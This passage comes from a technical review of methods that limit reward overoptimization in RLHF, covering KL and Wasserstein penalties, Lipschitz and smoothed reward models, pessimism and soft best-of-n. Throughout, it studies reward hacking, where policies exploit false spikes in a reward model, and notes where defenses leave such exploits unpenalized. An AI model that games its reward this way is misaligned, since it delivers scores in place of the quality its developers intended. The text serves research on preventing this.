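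With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting Gemma-2B policies beat policies trained with a KL penalty 61 percent of the time on summaries and 62 percent on dialogue. With Gemma-7B, the win rate on summaries was only 53 percent. Each 2B result comes from five rounds of 50 prompts. Puzzlingly, computing the distance more precisely, with 30 iterations instead of 10, lowered the win rate on summaries from 61 to 54 percent. Na and colleagues did not track a gold score during training, so their results show better responses but don't establish that the policies exploited the reward model less.

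In theory, a Wasserstein penalty and a Lipschitz reward complement each other. When the penalty is β times the distance between whole responses, the best policy replaces each reference response y with the response y′ that maximizes

r(x, y′) − β · distance(y, y′).

With a penalty of β per unit of distance, a change is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than β per unit, so the penalty alone favors the steepest gains. If β is 0.1 per token edit, a false 3-point spike one edit away still gains 2.9 points after the penalty, while a real 3-point improvement 40 edits away loses 1 point. Smoothing the reward model shrinks the spike, but if the model's Lipschitz constant L falls below β, no change is worthwhile and the policy stays where it is.

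The earlier bound, in which reward error grows by at most L + M times the Wasserstein distance, doesn't apply to the distance that Na and colleagues use. Their distance adds up differences between next-token probabilities instead of comparing whole responses. Suppose the reference policy begins an answer with "No" and the new policy begins with "Yes", and the two words are 0.3 apart. If the new policy then continues exactly as the reference policy would after "Yes", the total distance is 0.3. But the two answers may have almost nothing in common, so a Lipschitz reward could score them very differently.

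A similar bound does hold if the expected error changes smoothly with the choice of each token. The expected error of a partial response is the average reward error that would result if the reference policy finished it. If changing the latest token changes this average by at most H times the distance between the two tokens, the total growth in error is at most H times the sum of the token-level distances, averaged over the new policy's responses. A smooth reward doesn't guarantee this condition. In the example, changing "No" to "Yes" could change the expected error sharply.

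*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures distance for whole responses. Its reward model condenses each response into a vector and learns to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, reward-hacked responses were unusually far from those of the policy before reinforcement learning. The method penalizes that distance, and Miao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the vector space. However, the reward model also defines that space, so an exploit that it places among ordinary responses isn't penalized.

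### Which combinations are worthwhile?

A KL penalty and pessimism overlap the most. Adding a KL penalty to PET, a pessimistic method, lowered the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 percent, which suggests that the combination penalized the policy twice for the same risk. KL and token-level Wasserstein penalties are also close substitutes, since their sizes had a correlation of 0.917 during training.

Limiting both the reward's range and KL helps mainly when optimization is light. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) apply the square-root-of-KL bound to the true reward. For any reward with a limited range, including Preference As Reward, that bound is tighter than the range only when KL is below 2 nats. The smoothing in their title applies to the choice among n responses. They analyze soft best-of-n, an existing method that picks one response at random,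 with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. They found that it reduced overoptimization, especially when the reward model was poor.

Smoothing acts mainly on spikes near ordinary responses, so it pairs best with methods that act farther away, such as a KL penalty, a limited reward range or pessimism. Gradient regularization also targets sharp peaks, so it probably overlaps with smoothing. Kim and Sim's image experiments support this. With three of the four fine-tuning methods, flattening both the reward and the generator's weights raised the ImageReward score by less than the sum of the separate gains.

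None of these papers on language models compares its method with a smoothed reward model, at equal KL or equal compute. The comparison of reference resets with fixed KL penalties holds KL constant, but every policy in it trained against an ordinary reward model. Tamber and colleagues trained policies on hardened reward models and varied the strength of the KL penalty, but tested no other defense.

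Kim and Sim made the closest direct comparison, on images. Reward flattening scored higher on ImageReward than weight flattening with two of the four fine-tuning methods and lower with the other two.
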